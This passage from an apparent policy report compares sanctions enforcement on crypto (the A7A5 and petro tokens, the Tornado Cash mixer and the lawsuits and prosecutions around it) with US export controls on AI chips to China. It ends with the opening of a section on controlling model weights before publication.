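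Data centres have less legal reason than banks to check their customers. OFAC can fine a bank that unknowingly dealt with a sanctioned party, while the November rule depends on what the supplier knew. American export rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving it takes time. A Chinese developer may also be an operator's largest customer, which gives the operator a reason not to check. A duty to check the ultimate parent of every customer renting more than, say, 200 H100s would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could ask to see the record of the check.

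Resellers are the weak point in banking and are likely to be one in chip rental too. RUSI describes brokers who hold accounts at legitimate exchanges and use them to move money for clients the exchange never sees. A company in Singapore could rent 5,000 chips and sublet them to developers in China, while the data centre saw only one respectable tenant. Banks that handle payments for other banks ask those banks about their customers and close the accounts of any that won't answer. Data centres could do the same with tenants that sublet, starting with the largest.

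## Expect the target to build its own substitute

Chinese developers who can't buy or rent American chips can turn to Chinese ones, much as Russian importers who lost their banking routes turned to the A7A5 token. A government under pressure through a system it shares with its rivals has a reason to pay for its own. People usually expect the replacement to be worse but beyond the enforcer's reach. Two state-backed tokens show how far that holds for crypto. Venezuela's petro never became a working currency, while A7A5 moved more than $100 billion in its first year and then lost almost all of its volume.

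### The petro

Nicolás Maduro's government began selling the petro in February 2018, six months after the United States restricted its borrowing. The government said each token was worth a barrel of Venezuelan oil and was backed by untapped reserves near the town of Atapirire. But holders couldn't exchange a petro for a barrel, and Reuters reporters who visited Atapirire that August found little sign that anyone was developing the field.

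Washington barred Americans from dealing in the petro a month after sales began, and no major exchange listed it. Venezuela's government tried to create demand by charging for passports in petros and paying pensioners' bonuses in them, but people had few places to spend them. It closed the project in January 2024, after a corruption scandal at the agency in charge.

Venezuelans were willing to use crypto. A Chainalysis analyst told Fortune (2026) that citizens had used it to protect themselves from hyperinflation. But by 2024 Venezuela had abandoned its own token, and the state oil company was asking buyers to pay instead in USDT, whose issuer freezes wallets linked to American sanctions.

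### How A7A5 works

According to registry documents in RFE/RL's *The Fugitive Oligarch, The Cryptocurrency, And A 'Wild' Kremlin-Blessed Sanctions Evasion Scheme*, A7A5's Kyrgyz issuer, Old Vector, was first registered in December 2024 and gets the coin from another company, A7-Kyrgyzstan. *What the A7A5 stablecoin did after Grinex collapsed*, by Smart, Curtis and Gorbach of Crystal Intelligence (2026), identifies Old Vector's co-owners as Promsvyazbank (PSB), the Russian defence bank, and Ilan Shor, a Moldovan-Russian businessman whom a Moldovan court convicted of fraud. Each token is meant to match one rouble on deposit. The paper places the deposits in a Kyrgyz bank but also describes PSB as the holder of the reserves.

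A Russian importer buys A7A5 with roubles, swaps it for USDT and sends the USDT to a supplier abroad. Grinex was one of the few places where holders could turn the token back into roubles. Most swaps into USDT used "wrapped" A7A5, a second token that stands for the first but has a different contract address, so a firm that blocks only the original address would miss them. Holders also earn interest, which the project has advertised at 13 percent, so they lose little by waiting.

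PSB's chairman says the A7 platform has 15,000 regular customers and handles up to 2,000 payments a day (Aris 2026, *Russia's ruble stablecoin has turned over $140bn since launch*). A7 says 90 percent of its flows are with Asia, mainly China. But Crystal's researchers found that transfers of its A7A5 token followed Moscow's working hours, and they found no East Asian user base. Both may be right if importers convert A7A5 to USDT in Russia and pay their Hong Kong suppliers in USDT.

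A system that one target builds can also serve other targets. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the whole A7 network as a transnational criminal organization. *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026) describes companies set up to disguise payments as ordinary trade. The Treasury says Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard used the network, and also links it to North Korean thefts from crypto exchanges.

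Nobody outside the project can freeze A7A5, but its operators can destroy tokens and issue new ones. FXStreet (2025) reported that they did this with more than 80 percent of the supply after the American sanctions of August 2025, which cut the visible link between old and new wallets. But importers need USDT to pay anyone who won't take A7A5. Tether can freeze USDT, and A7A5's operators can't reissue it.

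### Volume after each round of sanctions

| Period | Sanctions in force | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | None on A7A5's issuer | Over $1 billion a day; $41.2 billion in total |
| January 2026 | American, British and EU | About $500 million a day; over $100 billion in total |
| From mid-April 2026 | The same, and Grinex had closed | Net transfers about half their earlier level, then lower still |
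| July 2026 | The same, with wider EU and British measures | Average daily volume 96% below the peak |
| August 2026 | The same, with four more EU listings tied to A7 | About $6 million a month of apparently genuine transfers |

The first row comes from Cyprus Mail (2025) and the second from Bloomberg Law's *Russia-Linked Stablecoin’s Transactions Top $100 Billion in Year* (2026). Both reports rely on Elliptic. The July 2026 figure, from the Ukrainian news report *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (24 Канал, 2026), also relies on Elliptic. The April and August figures are from Crystal. TRM Labs' *EU's 21st Package Extends Crypto Sanctions to Third Countries* describes the EU's four listings.

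The token A7A5 stayed in use after the American sanctions. If the totals are comparable, about $59 billion or more moved through it between early August 2025 and late January 2026. That is an average of roughly $340 million a day, about a third of the rate before the sanctions. Russia legally recognized A7A5 for foreign trade during those months. The steepest fall came in the spring of 2026.

Western governments didn't cause all of that fall. The Ukrainian report also attributes it to Russia's central bank, which tightened its control over card purchases of A7A5 in late 2025, and to Grinex, which stopped accepting card payments in April. Then the hack, a theft of less than $14 million, closed Grinex. Sanctions had probably contributed to the damage by keeping the token off well-known exchanges, so the loss of one exchange cut off most users. A dollar stablecoin would have survived a similar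 closure because it trades in hundreds of places.

Four wallets hold almost all of the remaining supply, which is worth about $470 million. Smart and colleagues attribute one wallet to the Grinex hacker and the other three to the operators. They estimate that only about 19% of the value moved in the previous three months was real use. The rest was mostly operators passing tokens between their own accounts. They describe the token as parked because the operators could bring it back through a new exchange.

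A7A5's cumulative turnover is a poor guide to what it achieved. PSB's chairman put the total at nearly $140 billion in August 2026, while FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026). The $17 billion that FinCEN traced through A7's front companies between January 2025 and June 2026, or nearly $1 billion a month, is more useful. A7 claimed to have handled $91.5 billion by January 2026, about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN probably missed some payments, but the gap between its $17 billion and A7's claim suggests that A7 also exaggerated its total.

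A7's payment agents can outlast its token. Their customers can pay in cash or by bank transfer. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also describes promissory notes backed by A7A5 that holders redeem for cash through Telegram or at special offices. Russia is also building alternatives. Aris reports that Alfa Bank started a crypto service for foreign payments in July 2026 and charged lower fees than A7. Russia's central bank had planned to launch a digital rouble that September. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the threat of American secondary sanctions against China made private tokens a more immediate tool for Moscow than its own digital currency.

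Crypto therefore supports only part of the expected pattern. Pressure led Russia to build a worse system than the one it had lost, but enforcers could still reach the new system because users had to convert their money into dollars. The petro failed at the same conversion step. A7A5 also had six months to grow before the United States sanctioned its issuer, while the petro had one month, so enforcers may do better by acting before a substitute has regular customers.

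### China's share of its own chip market

Chinese companies supplied about 14 percent of the AI accelerators sold in China in both 2022 and 2023, according to the market research firm IDC. Their share rose to about 30 percent in 2024 and 41 percent in 2025, when they shipped around 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million cards sold. Nvidia's share fell from about 85 percent in 2022, by IDC's estimate, to 55 percent in 2025. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put its earlier share at 95 percent, which would make the fall look steeper.

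These shares count cards, which vary widely in performance. Most of the chips Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2025 were H20s, which have a low TPP. Huawei's Ascend 910C has more than five times the H20's TPP and about four-fifths of the H200's. But it reads and writes memory more slowly than either, which matters when it runs a trained model. China's domestic share of computing power could therefore be above or below 41 percent, depending on what buyers do with the chips.

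Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, and SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it could outperform Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system while using almost four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is acceptable to Huawei's customers.

Software is harder to replace. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running models. For a time, the Chinese substitute had a weakness like A7A5's, because DeepSeek still needed the American product for training, the hardest part of the job.

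### Memory and manufacturing

China's most advanced foundry, SMIC, can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and leaves more faulty chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had yet to produce a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

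China also needs high-bandwidth memory from abroad. The United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had built up stocks. Commerce has approved but not published Entity List entries for companies including CXMT, the Chinese company best placed to replace the imports. Delaying CXMT's listing could matter more than delaying DeepSeek's, because CXMT makes a part that could limit every Chinese AI chip.

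China's domestic share also includes chips that China did not manufacture. According to IDC, Huawei shipped about 800,000 cards in 2025, yet BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Either estimate may be wrong, but part of the gap could be stock from the two million or more TSMC chips that Huawei got through Sophgo. An Ascend 910C contains two such chips, so this stock alone could have supplied all 800,000 cards. If Huawei drew heavily on it, some of China's growth in 2025 came from an enforcement failure in Taiwan, and SMIC will have to replace that supply.

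### Did the controls cause the growth?

Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to develop its own chips anyway. It set up its state chip fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan, which included self-sufficiency targets, in 2015. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips. China also built leading solar panel and electric car industries without the pressure of a foreign ban.

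The timing of the growth fits Huang's view better than it fits the view that Beijing's plans caused it. In October 2022 the United States banned Nvidia from selling its best chips to China but still allowed slightly weaker versions, and the Chinese share barely moved. In October 2023 the United States banned those too, and the Chinese share doubled in the following year. Chinese cloud companies had been able to buy Huawei's chips for years but mostly hadn't. Beijing's plans seem to have funded the chipmakers, while the controls brought them customers, whose orders and complaints help a chipmaker improve.

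But the lost sales in 2025 are harder to attribute to Washington. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it, so some of the lost sales were Beijing's choice. Annual market shares don't separate the effects of the two governments' actions, and Huang has an obvious commercial interest in how the losses are explained.

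A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips they can deliver. Enforcing only the ban on finished chips would be close to subsidizing Huawei. Crypto has no equivalent to the ban on machines and memory, because issuing a token doesn't require scarce machinery.

### Selling the chips instead

The United States has also tried the opposite tactic, selling China good but not leading chips so that Chinese customers have less reason to switch to domestic ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The policy relies mainly on the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026.

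Under the rule, BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's B200 is well above the TPP limit. The seller must show that American customers won't wait longer as a result, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before export. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan are shipped through the United States first and incur the 25 percent tariff.

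A seller may export to China at most half the computing power it has shipped to American users in the same product. If Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s in the United States, it could send China 750,000. The cap counts every shipment since the product went on sale, so it will almost stop rising once American customers move to newer chips. But each product has its own cap, and there is no limit on the total for China.

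The rule keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai, which American officials can't visit freely, than for one in Malaysia, which they sometimes can. This makes sense if the goal is to encourage sales, but it complicates enforcement.

Legal purchases have been smaller than the rule allows. At $31,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would be roughly 80,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 or so H200s that Beijing held up in Hong Kong. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so releasing the held chips would add nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled over two years.

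The effect of legal H200 sales on smuggling is unclear, because Epoch AI's and Zakaria's estimates stop at the end of 2025. Legal H200s should lower the price smugglers can charge for the same chip, if Beijing lets buyers have them. They would not reduce demand for the B200 and its successors, so smugglers would probably concentrate on those. An investigator could test this by comparing black-market premiums for the H200 and B200 before and after a large legal delivery.

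Licensed sales give Washington less power than the wide use of USDT does, because nobody can remotely switch off an H200 in Shanghai. The leverage comes from buyers wanting the next chip and having to rewrite their software if they leave Nvidia. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in weakens both sources of leverage. It also means American sales alone can't stop the substitution, though they may affect its pace.

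### Two months for a token, years for a chip

Old Vector was registered in December 2024, and A7A5 was on sale by February 2025. Its developers could copy the code of existing stablecoins and put the token on existing blockchains. Huawei has been selling the Ascend 910 and its successors since 2019, but in 2025 its best chip was still behind an Nvidia chip from 2024. To catch up, China has to build lithography machines, factories and memory plants, each of which depends on suppliers with decades of experience. It then has to persuade programmers to change their software.

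A working substitute for American chips would be harder to control than A7A5. A7A5's users had to keep converting back to USDT, but a chip's owner can use it without anyone else's agreement. If Chinese factories can produce enough good accelerators, Washington will have no conversion point where it can monitor or block their use. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American law, a measure similar to the EU's ban on A7A5 transactions. The warning may discourage a data centre in Malaysia from buying the chips, but it is unlikely to discourage one in China.

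Chip controls can therefore realistically aim to delay China, but not to deny it chips permanently. How long the delay lasts depends less on how many H200s reach China than on when it can make its own memory and lithography machines. So few companies sell these that BIS can watch nearly every sale. If staff are short, inspectors should monitor those sales before pursuing resellers of chips that will be obsolete in a few years.

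## Control software that nobody runs: the Tornado Cash sanctions

The controls in the earlier sections all rely on a company that can refuse a deal, such as an exchange, a server maker or a data centre operator. Tornado Cash has no such company at its core. It is a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, which means it pools deposits to stop observers linking them to withdrawals. It consists of smart contracts that no one can change or switch off. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Most of its traffic disappeared within weeks, but the contracts kept running, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 after losing in court.

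### How the pools hide a payment

To move 1 ether privately, a user's computer picks a random secret and calculates a fingerprint from it, a number that is practically impossible to turn back into the secret. The user sends exactly 1 ether and the fingerprint to the contract, which adds the fingerprint to a public list.

When the user withdraws, their computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the user knows the secret behind one of the fingerprints on the list, without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address the user chooses. It also records a marker derived from the secret, so nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.

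The network fee for a withdrawal could still expose the user. A new address has no ether to pay it, and topping up that address from an old one would link the two on the ledger. Intermediaries called relayers therefore submit the withdrawal and pay the fee in exchange for a cut. In an example from *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the relayer keeps 0.02 ether and the new address gets 0.98.

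The Ethereum pools accept only deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, because a deposit of 7.31 ether would be easy to match with a withdrawal of 7.31. Privacy also depends on how many other people use the same pool. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, any given withdrawal has a one in a thousand chance of belonging to a particular depositor, as Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues explain in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

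### Why nobody could stop the contracts

The developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019 with a key that let them alter its contracts, and they gave up the key in 2020. After that, changing or stopping the pools would have required changing Ethereum itself, with the agreement of most of the people running its roughly 7,500 computers.

Holders of a token called TORN still managed some parts of the project by voting on matters such as its funds and its list of relayers. In May 2023 an attacker gained full control of this voting system, and the price of TORN fell by 40 percent. The attacker could take tokens held by the voting system but not the deposits in the pools, which had never depended on any vote.

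### The August 2022 designation

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 and listed its website and the Ethereum addresses of its pools. Brownworth and colleagues describe this as the first time OFAC had sanctioned a smart contract in which no intermediary holds users' funds.

The Treasury said criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. Much of the North Korean money came from the March 2022 theft of more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. The $7 billion is close to the total value of all deposits in the mixer, legal and illegal. Elliptic estimated at the time that at least $1.5 billion of it came from crime. That is still a large share for any financial service, but the gap between the two figures matters for judging who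 the sanctions affected.

### The services that withdrew

People usually reach a smart contract through a website, a wallet and companies that pass their requests to the blockchain. Many of these dropped Tornado Cash within days of the sanctions.

| Service | Response | Alternative for a determined user |
|---|---|---|
| Main Tornado Cash websites | Went offline | A copy of the site, or typed commands |
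| GitHub, which hosted the code | Removed the code and suspended contributors' accounts | Copies elsewhere |
| Circle, issuer of USDC | Froze about $75,000 in the pools | Deposit ether, which has no issuer |
| Infura and Alchemy, which connect wallets to Ethereum | Blocked requests to the contracts | Another provider, or one's own Ethereum computer |
| Some centralized exchanges | Refused transactions with the listed addresses | Brokers and exchanges that don't check |

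GitHub went further than the sanctions required when it removed the code. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon republished it there for teaching and research. In September OFAC explained that Americans could lawfully copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored a read-only version. During the roughly five weeks of uncertainty before that, a company at risk of heavy fines had good reason to be overcautious.

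Circle's freeze affected every depositor in the USDC pools, whatever the source of their money. Wu and colleagues excluded the Tornado Cash contracts from their study of frozen stablecoins because nobody can isolate an individual's intent in a shared pool. Unlike Circle, Tether froze nothing at first and waited for instructions from law enforcement.

The sanctions also caused trouble for ordinary recipients. Soon after the designation, somebody sent 0.1 ether from Tornado Cash to the public addresses of several celebrities, who had no way to refuse it. OFAC then said it would not prioritize such cases.

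### Builders, relays and a longer wait

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block, so the companies that assemble blocks might have been able to keep it off the ledger. The mining pool Ethermine, which had processed more of these transactions than any other pool, stopped processing them after the sanctions, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022).

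Since September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using miners, the network has picked a random participant, called the proposer, to add each block. Most proposers buy ready-made blocks from specialist firms called builders, through intermediaries called relays. The proposer sees who built the block and how much it pays, but not the transactions inside.

*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that relays that promised to follow OFAC's list at first handled more than 80 percent of the blocks that builders made. All of them still let some sanctioned transactions through. When OFAC added addresses on 8 November 2022, for instance, Flashbots' relay didn't update its list until two days later.

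The sanctions mainly delayed transactions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit profiteering from transaction order, reports a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues, in *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), estimated that firms intending to comply with the sanctions made 46 percent of Ethereum's blocks. They also estimated that censored transactions waited 85 percent longer on average, which was still only seconds.

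Partial refusal achieves little because a transaction needs only one willing builder. Brownworth and colleagues found that in late August 2023, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions went through one firm, Titan Builder, which made 10.6 percent of blocks that year after it started in February. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If only Titan accepted a transaction, the average wait would be just under two minutes, with about a 0.4 percent chance of waiting more than ten. Even if only one block in a hundred accepted it, the average wait would be 20 minutes, which is tolerable for someone hiding a payment.

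But the system depended on very few firms, and Brownworth and colleagues call its resistance to censorship fragile. If Titan had also stopped, users would have had to rely on much smaller builders.

The timing suggests that legal clarity changed builders' behaviour. A Texas court upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023, and the large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions within about two weeks. Before the ruling, some had probably doubted that the ban on dealing with Tornado Cash covered assembling a block. The two largest proposers, which added about 40 percent of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, and Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that no proposer in the sample changed its position.

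Money doesn't seem to explain why they held out. In a sample of 2.6 million blocks, priority fees, which users offer for faster processing, were 15 to 23 percent lower in blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the motive was philosophical. That may be right, but the comparison covers only blocks that proposers accepted, so it doesn't show whether they turned down a better offer for the same slot.

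Ethereum's developers have planned a change for late 2026 that would make it harder for builders to refuse transactions. A committee would list transactions that the next builder must include. In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger (2026) calculates that an attacker could bribe the whole committee to leave out a transaction for less than €2 a block, and proposes that any builder who omits a listed transaction forfeit the entire block reward. Either version would weaken enforcement by refusal, which mostly just delayed transactions.

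### Two measurements of the fall

Two studies measure what happened to the pools, and they agree on the timing but not on the size of the fall.

| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon |
| Period | January 2020 to December 2023 | January 2020 to June 2025 |
| Fall in weekly transactions | 72% | More than 90% |
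| Money in the Ethereum pools | Recovered, except in the 100-ether pool | Fell by more than two-thirds in 18 months |

Most of the difference in the third row comes from the pre-sanction figure each study uses. Brownworth and colleagues use the average since January 2020, when Tornado Cash was still small, and find that weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307. Cristodaro and colleagues give a pre-sanction average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum. This is probably the level in the busiest months. It can't be an average for the whole period, because at that rate the pools would have reached the study's total of 201,751 Ethereum deposits up to June 2025 in about a year. A fall from 3,800 to 307 is 92 percent, so both studies describe much the same low level of use after the sanctions.

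The study of three blockchains adds evidence that the fall spread beyond American infrastructure. Volumes also fell by more than 90 percent on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States than Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this happened because wallets use the same compliance software on all three chains and many users pass through Ethereum before mixing elsewhere.

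When the United States removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, use of it barely changed. The study's abstract describes a limited recovery, but none of its measures show one over the following three months. Cristodaro and colleagues explain this as a kind of bank run. Each departure makes the pool less private for those who stay, which gives them a reason to leave, and the process doesn't reverse when the law changes.

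The figures for money in the pools are harder to reconcile. Brownworth and colleagues found that the 100-ether pool held about 4,300 ether less on average after the sanctions, while the other three together held about 2,400 more. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their own table leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, roughly twice what would remain after such a loss. The evidence for a lasting fall in traffic is therefore much stronger than for a lasting fall in deposits.

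By 6 December 2026 the pools had grown to about 306,483 ether, worth around $444 million, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). That is about double the June 2025 figure and well above the 200,000 that Cristodaro and colleagues give from before the sanctions. A large balance doesn't require many users, and nobody has published a breakdown of whose money it is.

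Neither study has a comparison group, such as a similar mixer that wasn't sanctioned, and crypto prices were low in late 2022. Still, a sharp break on three blockchains around the same week is unlikely to be a coincidence. The sanctions may not have been the only cause, because Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the designation, and weekly data can't separate the effects of the two events. The studies also miss people who moved to other privacy tools, since Cristodaro and colleagues excluded copies of Tornado Cash and couldn't observe private routes between blockchains.

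### Honest users and thieves

On the day of the designation, 230 people withdrew 48,900 ether, an average of more than 200 each. Brownworth and colleagues found that the number of addresses depositing for the first time then fell from about 297 a week to 70.

People who use Tornado Cash to hide a salary or a donation from curious neighbours usually depend on the services that withdrew. They find the mixer through its website and later sell their ether on an exchange that follows the rules. The ledger shows that the ether came out of a Tornado Cash pool but not who deposited it, so the exchange may refuse it even if the customer earned it honestly.

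The 100-ether pool shrank most, while the small pools declined more gradually, and Cristodaro and colleagues infer that people with less at stake worried less about enforcement. This doesn't necessarily mean that casual users suffered less, because pool size is a poor guide to whether a user is honest. Thieves with large hauls use the 100-ether pool, but so do wealthy people and companies with lawyers who tell them to leave. Nobody has sorted the deposits by motive, so the evidence that casual users suffered most rests on the collapse in new users and on how the restrictions worked.

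North Korea's hackers could manage without the website or an obliging exchange. After the designation they used other mixers, including Sinbad, a service with operators and servers, which American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut down in November 2023. In March 2024 Elliptic reported that the hackers had returned to Tornado Cash with money stolen from the exchange HTX and a related network. Elliptic thought they returned because few large mixers were left and police couldn't seize Tornado Cash. So the sanctions pushed the thieves elsewhere for a while, but they came back after the authorities closed Sinbad.

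Sanctions can still make a mixer worse for thieves by driving honest users out. In June 2025, the 100-ether pool had 1,294 deposits that nobody had withdrawn. If a thief had then added 50,000 ether in 500 deposits, the thief would have owned 28 percent of the deposits in the pool, and an investigator could have guessed that about the same share of withdrawals were the thief's. The guess would have been better if the thief withdrew everything quickly. A patient thief could wait for the pool to refill, as it has done.

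### Van Loon v. Treasury

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022, and the exchange Coinbase paid their legal costs. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without revealing the rest of their finances. The case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most American sanctions, lets the president block property in which a foreign person or organization has an interest.

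The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash was an organization made up of its founders, developers and TORN holders, and that the contracts were its property because they earned the organization income. Treasury regulations define property broadly, to include contracts and services. The Texas court agreed in August 2023.

On 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. It reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning something means being able to keep others from using it. Nobody, including the developers, can keep others from using the immutable pools. The court also rejected the Treasury's broader definitions of property. It found that the pools aren't contracts, because a contract needs two parties and a user here deals only with software. It treated the software as a tool rather than a service, because no person performs a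 service when it runs. Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026) explains that immutable contracts without administrator keys aren't property that the 1977 act allows the government to sanction.

The ruling could let a criminal group put a service beyond sanctions by giving up the ability to change its code. The court acknowledged the dangers of uncontrollable software but left it to Congress to update a law written before the modern internet. The ruling doesn't protect contracts that somebody can still change, such as the ones Tether and Circle run. OFAC can still list the people who operate a website or a relayer, and Americans still can't deal with North Korean hackers through any software. But the Treasury lost the power to ban everyone, including people with honest reasons, from using the pools.

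The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list four months after the ruling and argued that this ended the case. The Texas judge disagreed and in April 2025 barred the department from enforcing the designation again. Roman Semenov, a founder whom OFAC had listed separately in August 2023, stayed on the list.

### Prosecuting the developers

The court rulings on the contracts didn't settle whether the developers had committed crimes. Dutch and American prosecutors focused their cases on what the developers did around the pools, such as running the website and profiting from TORN.

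A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held the developers responsible for how the software worked because they had designed it without effective barriers to abuse. The judges did not accept the software's ability to run by itself as a defence, since the developers had chosen that too. Pertsev left prison in February 2025 under electronic monitoring to prepare an appeal.

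US prosecutors charged Semenov and another founder, Roman Storm, in August 2023. Semenov has not appeared in court. On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on the more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to break sanctions. Storm has asked the judge to throw out the conviction.

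The website was important evidence about how much control the founders had. After the Ronin theft, the developers added a filter to the site that blocked addresses on OFAC's list. Prosecutors argued that the filter was easy to evade, because a thief could move the money to a new address first or bypass the website. The defence argued that the founders could do nothing about the contracts. Both points are correct, so the case depends on how much responsibility the founders bear for running a website that made it convenient to use contracts they couldn't shut down.

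Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Developers of similar tools now have to weigh that assurance against Storm's conviction and Pertsev's sentence.

Roman Sterlingov, by contrast, ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog as a business that held its customers' coins. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court has upheld his conviction. The court found the blockchain evidence sufficiently reliable, resolving some of the doubts raised at trial in the prosecutors' favour. Imprisoning an operator like Sterlingov can close a mixer, but Pertsev's imprisonment had no effect on the Tornado Cash pools, although it may deter other developers.

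### A flaw that nobody can repair

The feature that protected the pools from the Treasury also prevents anyone from fixing them. On 6 December 2026 Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that the mathematical system behind Tornado Cash's proofs is no longer secure, even against ordinary computers. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

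The contracts pay anyone who presents a valid proof, so an attacker who could forge one could withdraw money without having made a deposit. Drake said a single forged proof could drain the pools. Tornado Cash can't switch to a stronger system by a vote of its members, as some other privacy services can, so the researchers told its users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks. According to CoinLab, about 5,150 ether, or 1.7 percent of the total, left in the first three hours, and no one had reported an attack.

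If most users follow the advice, a technical warning will have emptied the pools more than the sanctions did. Copies of the code with a stronger proof system could then replace the pools, but they would start with few users' deposits to hide among.

### What other software shares with Tornado Cash

The sanctions hurt Tornado Cash through the services around its code. Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation weakened with distance from the user. Users left in large numbers, and many block builders eventually refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, but nobody running Ethereum's computers tried to reject blocks that contained them. Another control on software could get similar help from websites, code hosts and payment companies, especially if the rules made clear what they must refuse.

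The effect of losing those services depends on what the software needs. Tornado Cash needs many users to hide each one's transactions, so the departure of honest users also harmed those who stayed. Software that runs on its owner's computer without relying on other users, such as an open-weight model, works just as well when other people stop using it. A ban on such software is therefore less likely to reduce its use as steeply as use of Tornado Cash fell after August 2022, and it would hardly affect a skilled user who has a copy.

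## Control model weights before they are published

Nobody could stop Tornado Cash after its developers gave up the key to its contracts. Publishing a model's weights is a similar step, because the developer can't recall the copies. Before publication, one company holds the weights, so a government that wants to limit who gets them has one party to deal with. The United States has tried twice to control models at this stage. A January 2025 rule required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but nobody enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two models on its servers, but withdrew the order 18 days later.

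### One holder, one file, one decision

While a model is closed, its weights are stored on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer decides who may copy them. It can test the model, postpone the release or keep the model closed for good. If it waits three months and finds nothing wrong, it has lost only that time, but if it publishes the weights and then learns that the model helps people make a biological weapon, it can't take back the copies that others have downloaded.

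Each extra copy weakens this control, even if the new holder is trustworthy. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of getting the weights from any one site. If the developer stores them at 20 sites, and thefts at different sites are unrelated, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, made the same argument without numbers. It argued that sending a model to any foreign country raised the risk of theft, even if the recipient had passed checks and the country was an ally with strong export controls.

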